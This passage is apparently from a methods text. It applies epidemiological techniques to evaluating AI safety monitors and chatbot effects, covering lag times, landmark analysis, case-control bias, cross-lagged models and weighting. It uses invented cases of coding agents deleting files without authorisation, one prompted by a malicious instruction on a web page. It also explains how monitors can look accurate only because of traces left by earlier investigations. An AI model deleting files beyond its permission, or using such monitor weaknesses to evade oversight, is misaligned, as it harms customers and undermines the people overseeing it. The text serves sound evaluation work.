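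Statisticians who analyse drug trials work with quantities of this kind. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* (Olarte Parra, Daniel and Bartlett, 2022) discusses trials in which something happens after treatment starts, such as a switch to another drug, that hides the outcome or changes what it means. One accepted strategy is to define the treatment's effect as what it would have been if that event had been prevented. This effect is hypothetical, but people can still criticise the assumptions behind it.

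Two decisions depend on the hypothetical number, whether or not anyone calculates it. When a developer updates its monitor and compares the new score with the old threshold, the new score has to mean the same thing as the old one. Otherwise, the restriction can lower the score and cause its own removal. When a product team proposes to drop the approval step because incidents are rare, it is using the risk with approval to estimate the risk without it. This assumes that approval has no effect, which is much more speculative than most of the estimates an evaluator would consider too weak to publish.

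A better estimate can draw on several kinds of evidence. The developer may have records from before the restriction, although Liley and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell whether an old score has become inaccurate because the world changed or because the response worked. The developer may also be able to model the restriction's effect if it recorded when each restriction began and ended and what the staff knew when they imposed it. Or it can leave a randomly chosen group of agents without scores, which gives the clearest estimate but denies those agents' customers the protection.

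A rough estimate is often enough. Suppose the observed risk is 15% and the evaluator can say only that the restriction removes between a third and two-thirds of the risk. Without the restriction, the risk would be between 22.5% and 45%. That whole range is above the 20% threshold, so the developer should keep the restriction.

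## Measuring the signal before the outcome begins

Old records can help an evaluator estimate a risk, but only if their signal readings were taken before the harm began. A prospective study ensures this order because the evaluator takes the readings first and then waits to see which cases end in harm. For example, to test whether a filter that flags a coding agent's commands gives early warning of unauthorised deletions, the evaluator would record the filter's flags and then track which cases end in such a deletion.

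### Setting up the study

The evaluator first defines when the outcome starts, which may be well before anyone records it. A deletion incident starts when the agent removes the first file, but the incident log may show only when the customer complained. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the two times can be hours apart. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they proposed starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time given by Sepsis-3, a standard definition.

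The definition also changes who counts as a case. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and found sepsis in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of them. One prediction model's median warning time ranged from 1.4 to 4.5 hours, depending on the definition.

Next, the evaluator excludes cases already under way, for example by comparing each agent's workspace with a backup and removing any agent that has already deleted files without permission. The evaluator then takes the baseline reading on a date that anyone could have identified at the time, such as the first Monday in March or the agent's tenth day in service. The date can't be defined as "a week before the incident", because nobody knows on that day that an incident is a week away.

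The scoring method must then stay fixed, including the filter's version and threshold, the instructions to any AI model that grades transcripts, and the rule for combining several readings into one score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the combining rule matters. The sepsis model had an AUC of 0.86 when the evaluation used each patient's highest score before onset, and 0.62 when it counted every score separately. An evaluator who chose the rule after seeing both numbers could report whichever she preferred. Nobody can fairly check forecasts of how a language model will misbehave after release unless their scoring method is fixed in the same way.

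Dutta and colleagues kept their model's version, training settings and calibration unchanged throughout, and they stored its scores without showing them to clinicians. The scores therefore could not prompt clinicians to prevent the sepsis the model predicted, which would have made correct predictions look wrong. Doctors still acted on their own suspicions, however. A developer could likewise record a filter's output without acting on it, but only if customers' other safeguards are good enough to do without the filter for a month.

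The evaluator follows every agent for the same period, say 30 days, and looks equally hard for incidents among flagged and unflagged agents. If a customer cancels on day 12, the evaluator records the date and doesn't count the agent as having gone 30 days without an incident.

Throughout the study, someone has to log every change to the model, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the filters and the grader. An invented log might look like this:

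| Date | Component | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | System prompt | Agent must list files before deleting them | Customer complaints |
| 9 March | Filter | Threshold lowered from 0.8 to 0.6 | Missed incident on 6 March |
| 17 March | Grader | Supplier replaced the underlying model | Scheduled update |
| 24 March | Agent's model | Retrained on examples of refused deletions | Incident on 20 March |

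The reason for each change matters as much as its date. The threshold change on 9 March was a response to an incident, so the higher flag rate that follows it is partly an effect of the harm. The new grader on 17 March was unrelated to any incident, but it can shift the scores just as much. If the evaluator has kept the old transcripts, she can grade a sample of them with both versions to see how far the scores move when the agent's behaviour is identical. The retraining on 24 March makes the agent a different system, so she must decide, before she sees the results, whether to end follow-up on that date or include the retraining in the estimand. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* similarly requires cancer researchers, whatever method they use, to record when they ascertained any characteristic that emerged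 after follow-up began.

### Lagging the signal when incidents develop unnoticed

Even a careful prospective study can get the order wrong. A reading on 1 March comes before a customer's complaint on 3 March, but the agent may have deleted its first file on 28 February. The baseline check will miss this agent if the backup is a week old or if nobody thought to compare that file.

In medicine, a disease's latency includes the time when it exists but has not been diagnosed. Cancers can remain latent for years, and *The application of lag times in cancer pharmacoepidemiology* (2023) treats this as a key consideration in deciding which drug prescriptions to leave out of an analysis. Prescriptions from those years are open to protopathic bias, so analysts usually apply a lag, which means they ignore prescriptions from a set period before the recorded outcome.

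Suppose a developer's log contains 100 unauthorised deletions, and the filter flagged 60 of the agents during the month before the customer's report. For 45 of those 60, the first flag came in the last two days, when the filter was reacting to deletion commands the agent had already issued. A two-day lag excludes flags from those days and lowers the apparent early detection rate from 60% to 15%.

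The 45 late flags could have let the developer stop an agent before it deleted more, so a team that wants to limit damage should count them. But they don't show that the filter can identify a dangerous agent before it deletes anything.

Even the 15% may overstate the filter's performance, because the filter also flags agents that never delete anything. Suppose it flags 10% of incident-free agents over 30 days, with first flags spread evenly across the period. The evaluator gives each of these agents a comparison date and leaves out the same number of days before it. The table adds invented figures for other lags.

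| Lag | Days of readings left | Incident agents flagged | Other agents flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 60% | 10.0% | 6.0 |
| 1 day | 29 | 38% | 9.7% | 3.9 |
| 2 days | 28 | 15% | 9.3% | 1.6 |
| 7 days | 23 | 12% | 7.7% | 1.6 |
| 14 days | 16 | 8% | 5.3% | 1.5 |

The ratio drops steeply as the lag increases to two days and then barely changes, as one would expect if incidents typically run for up to two days before anyone reports them. Reporting several lags is useful because the two-day result alone wouldn't show whether the ratio was stable or still falling.

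A falling ratio doesn't prove reverse causation, however, because a lag would also lower the ratio if the flagged behaviour really did cause deletions, but only within a day or so. The evaluator therefore needs separate evidence of when incidents begin. She could take a sample of incidents, find the first deletion in the file-system records, and measure how long the customer took to report it. The main lag should be longer than most of these delays. If the typical delay is one day but one incident in ten goes unnoticed for ten days, a two-day lag will still count some reactions to harm as warnings of it. She should also choose the main lag before looking at the results, because the ratios in the table range from 1.5 to 6.0 and she could otherwise pick the lag that gives the answer she wants.

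A longer lag discards information. At a lag of 14 days, the filter has flagged 8 of the 100 incident agents, compared with about 5 expected from the rate among other agents. A useless filter would flag at least 8 about one time in six.

Lags also misclassify cases. Suppose the filter flags an agent minutes after it reads a malicious instruction on a web page, and the agent starts deleting files 36 hours later. If the customer complains the same day, a two-day lag discards a genuine warning and counts the agent as unflagged. For an attack that takes ten minutes from first command to last file, a two-day lag discards every reading that could have mattered. It makes sense to set different lags for fast and slow incidents or, where file-system records exist for every case, to cut off each agent's readings at its first deletion.

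### Landmark analysis and immortal time

A lag is usually counted back from the incident, whereas landmark analysis works forward from a fixed date, the landmark. The analyst classifies every case by what was known on that date, drops those that have already had the outcome, and follows the rest. An agent first flagged after the landmark stays in the unflagged group.

The method is popular in cancer research because it deals with immortal time bias. Immortal time is a period of follow-up in which the outcome cannot happen because of how the study defines its groups. Yang, Burgess and Schooling, in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, ask whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. If the study starts follow-up when a scientist publishes the discovery, a winner must live long enough to receive the prize, whereas a colleague with similar work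 can die at any time and still count as a non-winner. Winners will therefore seem to live longer even if the prize has no effect on their health.

The same thing can make a useless safeguard look effective. Suppose 1,000 agents have 200 incidents spread evenly over 90 days, and the developer withdraws each agent after its first incident. On day 45, staff review half of the 900 agents still running, and the review changes nothing. Of the 450 reviewed agents, 50 (11%) later have an incident. The other 550 include the 100 that had an incident before day 45, so 150 of them (27%) have one in total. The review seems to have more than halved the risk. If day 45 is the landmark, the comparison includes only agents still running that day, and both groups have 50 incidents among 450 agents.

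Immortal time bias made the reviewed agents look safer than they were, and unlagged readings made flagged agents look more dangerous than they were. The two errors can occur in the same data set and partly cancel out, so a plausible result doesn't rule out either one. *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* (Weymann, Krebs and Regier, 2024) cites a recent review of studies using a national cancer database, which found that nearly 40% of the studies at risk of immortal time bias did not adjust for it.

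Starting follow-up later for only one group, for example at the award for winners and at publication for everyone else, doesn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues explain that the winners still had to survive until the award. They recommend starting eligibility, group membership and follow-up at the same moment, and excluding anyone exposed before then.

A landmark has its own drawbacks. *Quantifying Potential Immortal Time Bias in Observational Studies in Acute Severe Infection* points out that it ignores everything that happened earlier and that its estimates apply only to patients who survived to the landmark. These estimates may be of little use to a doctor who has to decide on treatment sooner. In a study of hormone therapy after cervical cancer, *Impact of Post-Primary Treatment Hormone Replacement Therapy on Survival in Women*, the number of women available for analysis fell from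 14,343 at a one-year landmark to 11,246 at three years and 8,998 at five. The hazard ratio for death with the therapy rose from 0.66 at one year to 0.75 at three.

Misclassification can also be substantial. *Cutaneous immune-related adverse events independently predict overall survival with a grade-dependent association* examined whether lung cancer patients who develop a skin reaction to immunotherapy live longer. It set the landmark at 2.2 months, the median time at which the reactions appeared, and classed patients whose reaction came later as having had none. That rule therefore applied to roughly half of the reactions.

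Selection can also bias the result. If flagged behaviour leads quickly to incidents, the most dangerous flagged agents will be gone by day 45, and those that remain will make the flag look less alarming than it is. Weymann and colleagues describe an alternative, time-dependent analysis, which counts an agent as unflagged until its first flag and as flagged from then on. This uses all the data, but it would still count a flag raised in the middle of an unnoticed incident as a successful warning.

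Landmark analysis shares that weakness, because an agent that began deleting files on day 44 still counts as free of the outcome on day 45 if nobody has complained. An evaluator can add a lag by also dropping every agent whose incident is reported in the first two days after the landmark. The comparison then includes only agents that were probably harmless on the day of the reading.

### Why studies that start from incidents mislead

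After a series of incidents, a developer often collects the transcripts from just before each one, adds transcripts from ordinary agents, and trains a monitor to tell the two groups apart. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design. It takes little effort and works well for rare events. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue in *Temporal bias in case-control design* (2021) that the usual form of this design cannot give reliable predictions, because it samples cases at a moment that can be identified only after the outcome.

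They illustrate this temporal bias with the discovery of Lyme disease, which starts with a tick bite and progresses to a ring-shaped rash and then arthritis. The original researchers studied patients who already had arthritis. They noticed the earlier rash but missed the tick bites, which were further back. A doctor who relied on their findings would have sent home a patient with a fresh tick bite.

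Yuan and colleagues also tested the problem on insurance records, by predicting which women would give birth in 2015. They trained models on 30,000 women who did and 30,000 matched women who did not, using one month of records from three months before the delivery or a matched date. The models did well on other women sampled in the same way, but much worse when given everyone's records from January. Most women who would deliver in October, November or December were not yet pregnant in January or had only just conceived, and the models classed them with high confidence as women who would not give birth that year. A neural network did better than a simpler statistical model on the first test but worse on the January test, so the more complex algorithm only inflated the misleading score. Models trained on January records from the start scored between the two results, and their score was the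 realistic measure of how well January records could predict a birth that year.

The bias can also make a risk factor look stronger than it is. One study compared levels of a blood protein in people who had just had a heart attack and in healthy controls. Nobody had measured the patients earlier, so Yuan and colleagues simulated how the protein might have risen before the heart attack. When they assumed a gradual rise, the association at a random earlier date was between 17% and 64% of the published one. This range depends on the assumed trajectories, but the published figure would apply to prediction only if the patients' levels had been high all along.

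A lag doesn't remove temporal bias. A monitor trained on agents exactly two days before their incidents may avoid relying on the deletion commands themselves. But on an ordinary Monday nobody knows which agents are two days from an incident, and most of the dangerous ones will be further away. Likewise, the 15% in the worked example is a share of past incidents, not the probability that an agent flagged this Monday will delete files.

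Yuan and colleagues suggest starting from fixed calendar dates, as a prospective study does. An evaluator who has to work backwards from incidents can instead choose a random interval before each one, as long as the intervals reach back to when the agent was still behaving normally. Another option is to sample many periods from each agent's history and weight them by how common they are.

### Sepsis predictions before doctors act

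A monitor can also look good because somebody else has already noticed the danger and left signs of it in the data. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2024) examined how much this affected the measured performance of the Epic sepsis model, one of the most widely used prediction systems in American hospitals. Every 20 minutes, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 from a patient's electronic record, including whether the patient has received antibiotics. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more triggers an alert.

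The data covered 77,582 hospital stays between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. Kamran and colleagues left out patients who arrived with sepsis. They took the highest score in each stay up to a cut-off and compared three cut-offs: discharge, the moment the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and the first sign that a clinician suspected it. That sign was an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria.

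| Scores included | AUC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases that triggered an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. The share of alerts that were correct, 5%, is also about what a hospital would get by picking patients at random, since 4.9% of stays involved sepsis. The model separated patients well over the whole stay, but it was not useful in the hours when doctors did not suspect sepsis themselves.

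The AUC was still 0.61 when the cut-off was the first order for fluids, but only 0.53 when it was the first order for a blood culture, which doctors tend to request when they strongly suspect an infection. This is consistent with the model picking up clinicians' suspicions.

The AUC may also have fallen because the earlier cut-off left the model less data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any of the clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. A good part of the Epic model's drop therefore probably reflects the difficulty of predicting earlier, and only the rest can be attributed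 to its use of what doctors had done.

The length of the windows may also have contributed. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, whereas patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. A longer stay gives more chances for one high score, so this difference would lower the AUC at the middle cut-off whatever the doctors did. Following everyone for the same period would have avoided the problem.

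*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* suggests that the lack of early warning was not limited to Michigan. It covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023 and found that the median lead time of the alerts was zero minutes.

Epic has since released a second version, which each hospital system trains on its own data. Dutta and colleagues tested it at nine hospitals and applied the same kind of cut-offs. They report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, but their evidence for this is limited. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC was 0.89 and did not fall when they kept only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic. However, they had set Sepsis-3 onset at the first culture or antibiotic, so later scores were already excluded. The lactate test was not used to set onset, and with the first lactate order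 as the cut-off, the AUC fell to 0.75, while the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The second version seems to give some early warning, but less than the AUC of 0.89 implies.

### Traces of an investigation in a monitor's input

An AI company's records contain many signs that someone or something has already flagged a case, much as an order for a blood culture shows that a doctor already suspects an infection. An investigator adds a note to a customer's account or switches on more detailed logging. A safety filter replaces a reply with a refusal, displays a helpline banner or hands the conversation to a stricter model. A monitor that receives any of these as input can give a dangerous case a high score because a person or another safeguard has already identified it.

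An evaluator can test for this with the same three cut-offs, calculating the AUC from all readings, from those before the incident began, and from those before the first trace of anyone's suspicion. She needs a time stamp for every note, refusal, banner and handover. For agents that never had an incident, she should also cut the readings off at the first trace, or at a comparable date if there is none, so that both groups have similar amounts of material. A second monitor that never receives the traces, like Kamran and colleagues' comparison model, helps show how much of any drop in AUC is due to the earlier date.

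Deleting traces such as refusals from the transcripts leaves their consequences behind. After a refusal, a user may write "why won't you answer?" or rephrase the request repeatedly, and a monitor can learn to detect these replies instead. Cutting the transcript off just before the refusal removes both the refusal and the replies.

A monitor that fails at the earliest cut-off may still help staff decide which open cases to examine first, but it would be a poor replacement for them. If a developer found that the monitor was as accurate as its investigators and moved the investigators to other work, the monitor's input would no longer include their notes, and it would lose much of its accuracy.

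## Analysing repeated measurements when influence runs both ways

If an outcome happens only once, a reading taken before it begins shows the order of events. Loneliness among chatbot users is harder to study, because a lonely person may talk to a chatbot more, and doing so may make her lonelier. After a few months, loneliness and chatbot use could each have influenced the other many times. The same problem can arise with coding agents, because flags lead the developer to restrict an agent and the restriction affects its later flags. To separate the two directions, researchers measure both variables several times in the same people or agents, and call each round of measurement a wave.

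### The cross-lagged panel model

Psychologists usually analyse such data with a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each variable at one wave from both variables at the wave before. If C(t) is a person's chatbot use at wave t and L(t) is her loneliness, the two equations are:

C(t) = a·C(t−1) + b·L(t−1) + error

L(t) = c·L(t−1) + d·C(t−1) + error

The coefficients a and c measure how much each variable carries over from one wave to the next. The cross-lagged coefficients, b and d, are meant to capture influence. If b is positive, of two people who used chatbots equally at the last wave, the one who was lonelier then tends to use them more at this wave. If d is positive, of two people who were equally lonely at the last wave, the one who used chatbots more then tends to be lonelier at this wave. Researchers usually standardise the variables, so a d of 0.1 means that a person one standard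 deviation higher in chatbot use at one wave tends to be 0.1 standard deviations lonelier at the next.

Both coefficients describe predictive relationships, which can have many causes. In *Causal Effects of Time-Varying Exposures*, Mulder, Luijken and colleagues (2024) observe that researchers often treat cross-lagged coefficients as causal effects, sometimes only implicitly, through words such as "impact" or "spill over into". They add that these researchers pay little attention to stating the causal question, which leaves the estimand (the quantity to be estimated) unspecified.

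### How stable differences can look like influence

Suppose shy people are always lonelier than others and use chatbots more, but loneliness and chatbot use never affect each other. Stable differences between people account for two-thirds of the variation in each variable, and random fluctuation from wave to wave accounts for the rest. Across people, the correlation between usual loneliness and usual chatbot use is 0.6.

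A cross-lagged model fitted to these data will appear to show influence in both directions. One reading of loneliness is only a rough guide to a person's usual level. Their chatbot use gives more information about that level, so it helps predict their next reading without affecting it. If s is the stable share of the variation and r is the correlation between usual loneliness and usual chatbot use, both cross-lagged coefficients equal rs(1 − s) / (1 − r²s²), which is 0.16 in this example.

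Published coefficients are often about that size. *Dynamic development of psychological resources among parents and primary caregivers*, a study of resilience and personal growth, reports cross-lagged coefficients of 0.14 to 0.18. When the analysis separated out stable differences, the coefficients fell to between 0.07 and 0.11, and two of the four were no longer significant. A stable share of two-thirds is also realistic. In *Longitudinal associations between parent–child attachment and prosocial behaviour*, stable differences between adolescents accounted for 64.5% to 70.9% of the variation.

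Stable differences between AI agents can mislead an evaluator in the same way. If some customers always give their agents overly broad permissions, those agents may have more flags and more deletions every month. Last month's flags will then help predict this month's deletions, even if the flagged behaviour is harmless.

The random-intercept version of the model gives each person her own usual level of each variable. It splits every reading into the average for that wave, the person's stable distance from that average, and a temporary deviation, then applies the two equations only to the deviations. It therefore tests whether someone who uses chatbots more than usual for her will be lonelier than usual for her at the next wave. *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains that this adjusts for every stable difference whose influence is constant,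 including those nobody measured. In the invented example, both cross-lagged coefficients would drop to zero.

The method needs at least three waves, and *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* notes warnings that small samples with fewer than four waves can give unstable estimates. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* had three waves, and its random-intercept model failed to converge (the software could not find a solution), so the study used a version without random intercepts. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second wave were less lonely at the third, but perceived support also predicted later social anxiety, which predicted loneliness. Stable differences between students could account for part of either result.

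A random intercept also assumes that the unit's usual level stays the same throughout the study. If the developer retrains an AI model between waves, the model has no single usual level, so the evaluator should end the series at the retraining or treat the retrained model as a new unit.

### Problems that a random intercept leaves unsolved

The gap between waves may not match the time the influence takes. Marttila, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness*, surveyed 753 Finnish adults six times, six months apart. Using a related model that also removes stable differences, they found strong effects in both directions within the same wave, but none after six or 12 months. They suggest that problematic internet use and loneliness may affect each other over periods shorter than the gap between waves. The spacing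 can even make a two-way influence look one-way. If chatbot use changed loneliness within days but loneliness took months to change people's habits, surveys every six months might pick up only the slower effect.

The random intercept accounts only for stable differences between people, not for factors that change over time. A bereavement in March, for example, could increase someone's chatbot use that month and her loneliness in July. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* warns that random-intercept models can therefore produce the same kind of spurious findings as models without a random intercept.

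Measurement error can also make one variable appear to influence another when it does not. Suppose a person becomes lonelier in March, uses chatbots more because of it, and is still lonelier in July. If the March survey measured loneliness badly, people who gave the same answer will have differed in how lonely they were, and the lonelier ones will tend to have used chatbots more. Chatbot use will then predict loneliness in July among people with the same March answer, even if it has no effect on loneliness.

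### A year of chatbot use and loneliness

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, examined both directions over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the sample included 2,149 adults, half of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. There were four surveys, four months apart; 979 people completed all of them and 466 completed three.

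Each survey asked how often in the past four months participants had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so. Loneliness was measured with a single question about how emotionally isolated the person had felt over the same four months, and with a broader measure of social connection.

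| Measure of loneliness | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant effect |

Loneliness therefore predicted chatbot use on both measures, but only the single question provided evidence that chatbot use makes people lonelier. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes this difference to social connection being closer to a stable self-image. She would expect chatbots to change it only slightly, whereas feelings of isolation can shift within months.

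Measurement error could also explain the result, because a single question usually contains more random error than a broader measure, and such error can make chatbot use look like a cause of loneliness. In that case the broader measure gave the better answer, whereas if Dunn is right, it was too stable to show a real effect that the single question detected. Asking several questions about emotional isolation at each wave would help distinguish these explanations, because it would reduce the error without switching to a more stable trait. The lack of a detected effect on social connection is also weak evidence that no effect exists, since a variable that hardly changes has little variation to predict. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

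They also asked about major life events, including moving house, a breakup, a new relationship and becoming a parent. This accounts for some factors that change over time, but only those in the users' lives. Neither Hedrih nor the Association for Psychological Science mentions any record of changes to the chatbots during the year. The questions were about how often people used chatbots, so an hour of use in the first survey period counted the same as an hour in the last, even if the developer had retrained the model in between. An update that made a chatbot more attentive could increase people's use and also change how that use affected them. Without a record of updates, the study can estimate only an average effect across the versions people used, which may not apply to the next version.

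### What two studies of Character.AI users can show about direction

People have drawn firmer conclusions from a survey of users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, than its design allows. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults once, and about 240 of them also donated chat histories. The 11.8% who chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots reported lower well-being than others who used them about as intensively (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was wider among people who used the chatbots more intensively or confided in them more.

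Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) says the study showed that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse. The study could not have shown this, because it measured chatbot use and well-being at the same time. Well-being is the outcome in its equations only because the researchers chose it. Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the wider gap among intensive users: relying on chatbots may replace contact with people, or unhappy people may be more likely both to seek companionship from chatbots and to use them intensively. The chat histories don't resolve this, because well-being was measured only once and could have fallen before or after a given conversation.

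Much of the same team followed up with a second survey about a year after the first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, of whom 439 (37.1%) returned. The main analysis used two equations, shown here without the control variables:

engagement(2) = a·engagement(1)

well-being(2) = r·well-being(1) + b·engagement(2) + c·engagement(1)

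The coefficient c comes closest to a cross-lagged effect, and it was small and not significant for intensity of use, companionship or self-disclosure. The reported link to lower well-being is the product a·b, which was also small (−0.02 or −0.03) but mostly significant. Its second part, b, relates engagement to well-being measured in the same survey. If a user became unhappy during the year and turned to the chatbot more as a result, b would be negative even if the chatbot hadn't harmed her. The first equation leaves out earlier well-being, so the analysis doesn't estimate the reverse direction. With only two waves, it could not include random intercepts either.

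Zhang and colleagues considered whether Character.AI had changed during the study, but they could not tell because they had no access to the company's model updates or moderation policies. They did change one of their own measures, asking for a single main purpose in the first survey and a rating of each purpose in the second.

Of these studies, Folk and Dunn's provides the most evidence about the direction of influence, and its more consistent finding is that lonely people turn to chatbots. This is a problem for reading the Character.AI survey as evidence of harm, because companionship users would then have lower well-being even if the chatbots had no effect. Random assignment removes this ambiguity. In a randomized trial reported in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), two weeks with a chatbot eased loneliness no more than journaling did.

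### Reweighting the crisis-message example

In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, harm was about 67 times as frequent after a crisis message as without one, because the message went mostly to users at risk. If the evaluator recorded who was at risk before the message appeared, inverse probability weighting can correct the comparison.

The method weights each conversation by one divided by the probability of the response it received. A user at risk had an 80% chance of seeing the message, so each one who saw it gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. Each one who did not see it gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, because she represents the many similar users who did.

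| Conversations | Number | Probability of this response | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User at risk, message | 800 | 80% | 1.25 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Other user, message | 990 | 1% | 100 | 99,000 | 9.9 |
| User at risk, no message | 200 | 20% | 5 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Other user, no message | 98,010 | 99% | 1.01 | 99,000 | 9.9 |

After weighting, users at risk make up 1% of conversations both with and without a message. There would be 39.9 cases of harm per 100,000 conversations if everyone got the message (the first two rows) and 59.9 if nobody did (the last two). The message therefore prevents 20 cases per 100,000 conversations, and weighting lowers the ratio of harm with the message to harm without it from 67 to 0.67.

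The table uses expected values, and a real data set would vary from them. The 990 other users who saw the message have a weight of 100 each, and the expected number of harms among them is about 0.1. In roughly nine data sets out of ten, none of them comes to harm, and the estimate for "everyone gets the message" is about 30. In the tenth, one of them does. That case counts as 100, so the estimate rises to about 130, and the evaluator would conclude that the message more than doubles the rate of harm.

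She could avoid this by estimating the effect only among users at risk, where no weight is larger than 5. The message would reduce harm from 50 to 30 per 1,000 such users, which is probably the estimate the developer needs. She could also cap the weights, but this would bring back some of the original bias. The thesis *Methods for time-varying exposures* notes that there are few clear recommendations on handling large weights.

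### When an earlier response changes the next one

In that example, the evaluator could have avoided weighting by comparing users at risk with each other, doing the same for the rest, and averaging the two results. This ordinary adjustment fails when a response changes the risk that determines the next response. Mulder and colleagues call this pattern exposure-confounder feedback, and it is a form of time-varying confounding.

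Suppose 10,000 users are in crisis on two consecutive evenings. On the first evening, the system shows a crisis message to half of them, regardless of their condition. This message lowers the share in acute distress on the second evening from 60% to 30%. On the second evening, the system shows the message to 80% of the users in acute distress and 20% of the others. Without this second message, 10% of those in acute distress and 2% of the others come to harm. The message halves both rates.

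If everyone got both messages, 2.2% of users would come to harm (30% of users have a risk of 5%, and 70% have a risk of 1%), compared with 6.8% if nobody got either. The table compares three ways of estimating these numbers from the logs.

| Method | Both messages | Neither message | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare users as they are | 3.5% | 4.2% | 0.84 |
| Adjust for distress on the second evening | 2.8% | 5.6% | 0.50 |
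| Inverse probability weighting | 2.2% | 6.8% | 0.32 |

The unadjusted comparison understates the benefit because the second message went mainly to people in acute distress. Adjusting for that distress corrects the comparison for the second message but hides the effect of the first. The first message worked by reducing distress, so it seems to have done nothing when the evaluator compares only users who are equally distressed on the second evening. Because the first message affects distress on the second evening, and that distress affects who gets the second message, the estimate is biased whether or not the evaluator adjusts for it.

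Adjusting for distress can also make the first message look harmful. Suppose living alone increases both distress and harm, and nobody recorded who lives alone. A user who is still in acute distress after a message that usually helps is more likely to live alone than a distressed user who never saw the message. Among distressed users, those who saw the first message would then come to harm more often. Distress is a collider here, and adjusting for it links the message to living alone.

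Weighting avoids both problems because it uses distress only to calculate how likely each response was. A user who was not in acute distress and saw both messages had a 50% chance of seeing the first and a 20% chance of seeing the second, so her probability of seeing both was 10% and her weight is 10. For a distressed user who saw both, the probability was 40% and the weight is 2.5. In the weighted data, distress no longer affects who sees the second message, but the first message can still reduce distress.

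### Marginal structural models

With two evenings there are four possible plans. In the example, harm follows in 6.8% of users with no message, 4.4% with only the first, 3.4% with only the second and 2.2% with both. With ten evenings there are 1,024 plans, and few users will have followed any one of them. A marginal structural model summarises the risk under all the plans with a small number of coefficients. For two evenings it could be:

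log P(Yᵖ = 1) = β₀ + β₁m₁ + β₂m₂

Yᵖ is the outcome if the system follows plan p, and m₁ and m₂ are 1 if the plan includes that evening's message and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the first message multiplies the risk by 0.65 and the second by 0.5, and these two numbers reproduce all four risks. "Structural" means the model describes what would happen under each plan, not just who received which messages. "Marginal" means it averages over users' distress instead of holding it fixed.

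The analysis has five steps:

1. Choose the plans to compare, the outcome and the date on which follow-up ends.
2. For each evening, estimate every user's probability of seeing the message from her earlier messages and her condition just before that evening's decision.
3. Take the probability of the response she actually received each evening, multiply these probabilities together, and divide one by the result to get her weight.
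4. Fit the marginal structural model to the weighted data, with only the messages as predictors.
5. Calculate the uncertainty by repeating steps 2 to 4 on random resamples of users, because the weighted data contain more conversations than really took place.

Analysts often multiply each weight by the probability of the same messages given only the user's earlier messages. These stabilised weights vary less, which usually makes the estimates more precise.

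A cross-lagged model can also handle feedback because it describes the whole process, including how messages change distress and how distress leads to harm, but all of those relationships must be specified correctly. Inverse probability weighting needs a correct model of who gets the message, but not of how distress arises or leads to harm. Mulder and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations and found that relying on more assumptions did not always produce more bias. An evaluator who understands the system well might reasonably use either.

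### The assumptions behind the weights

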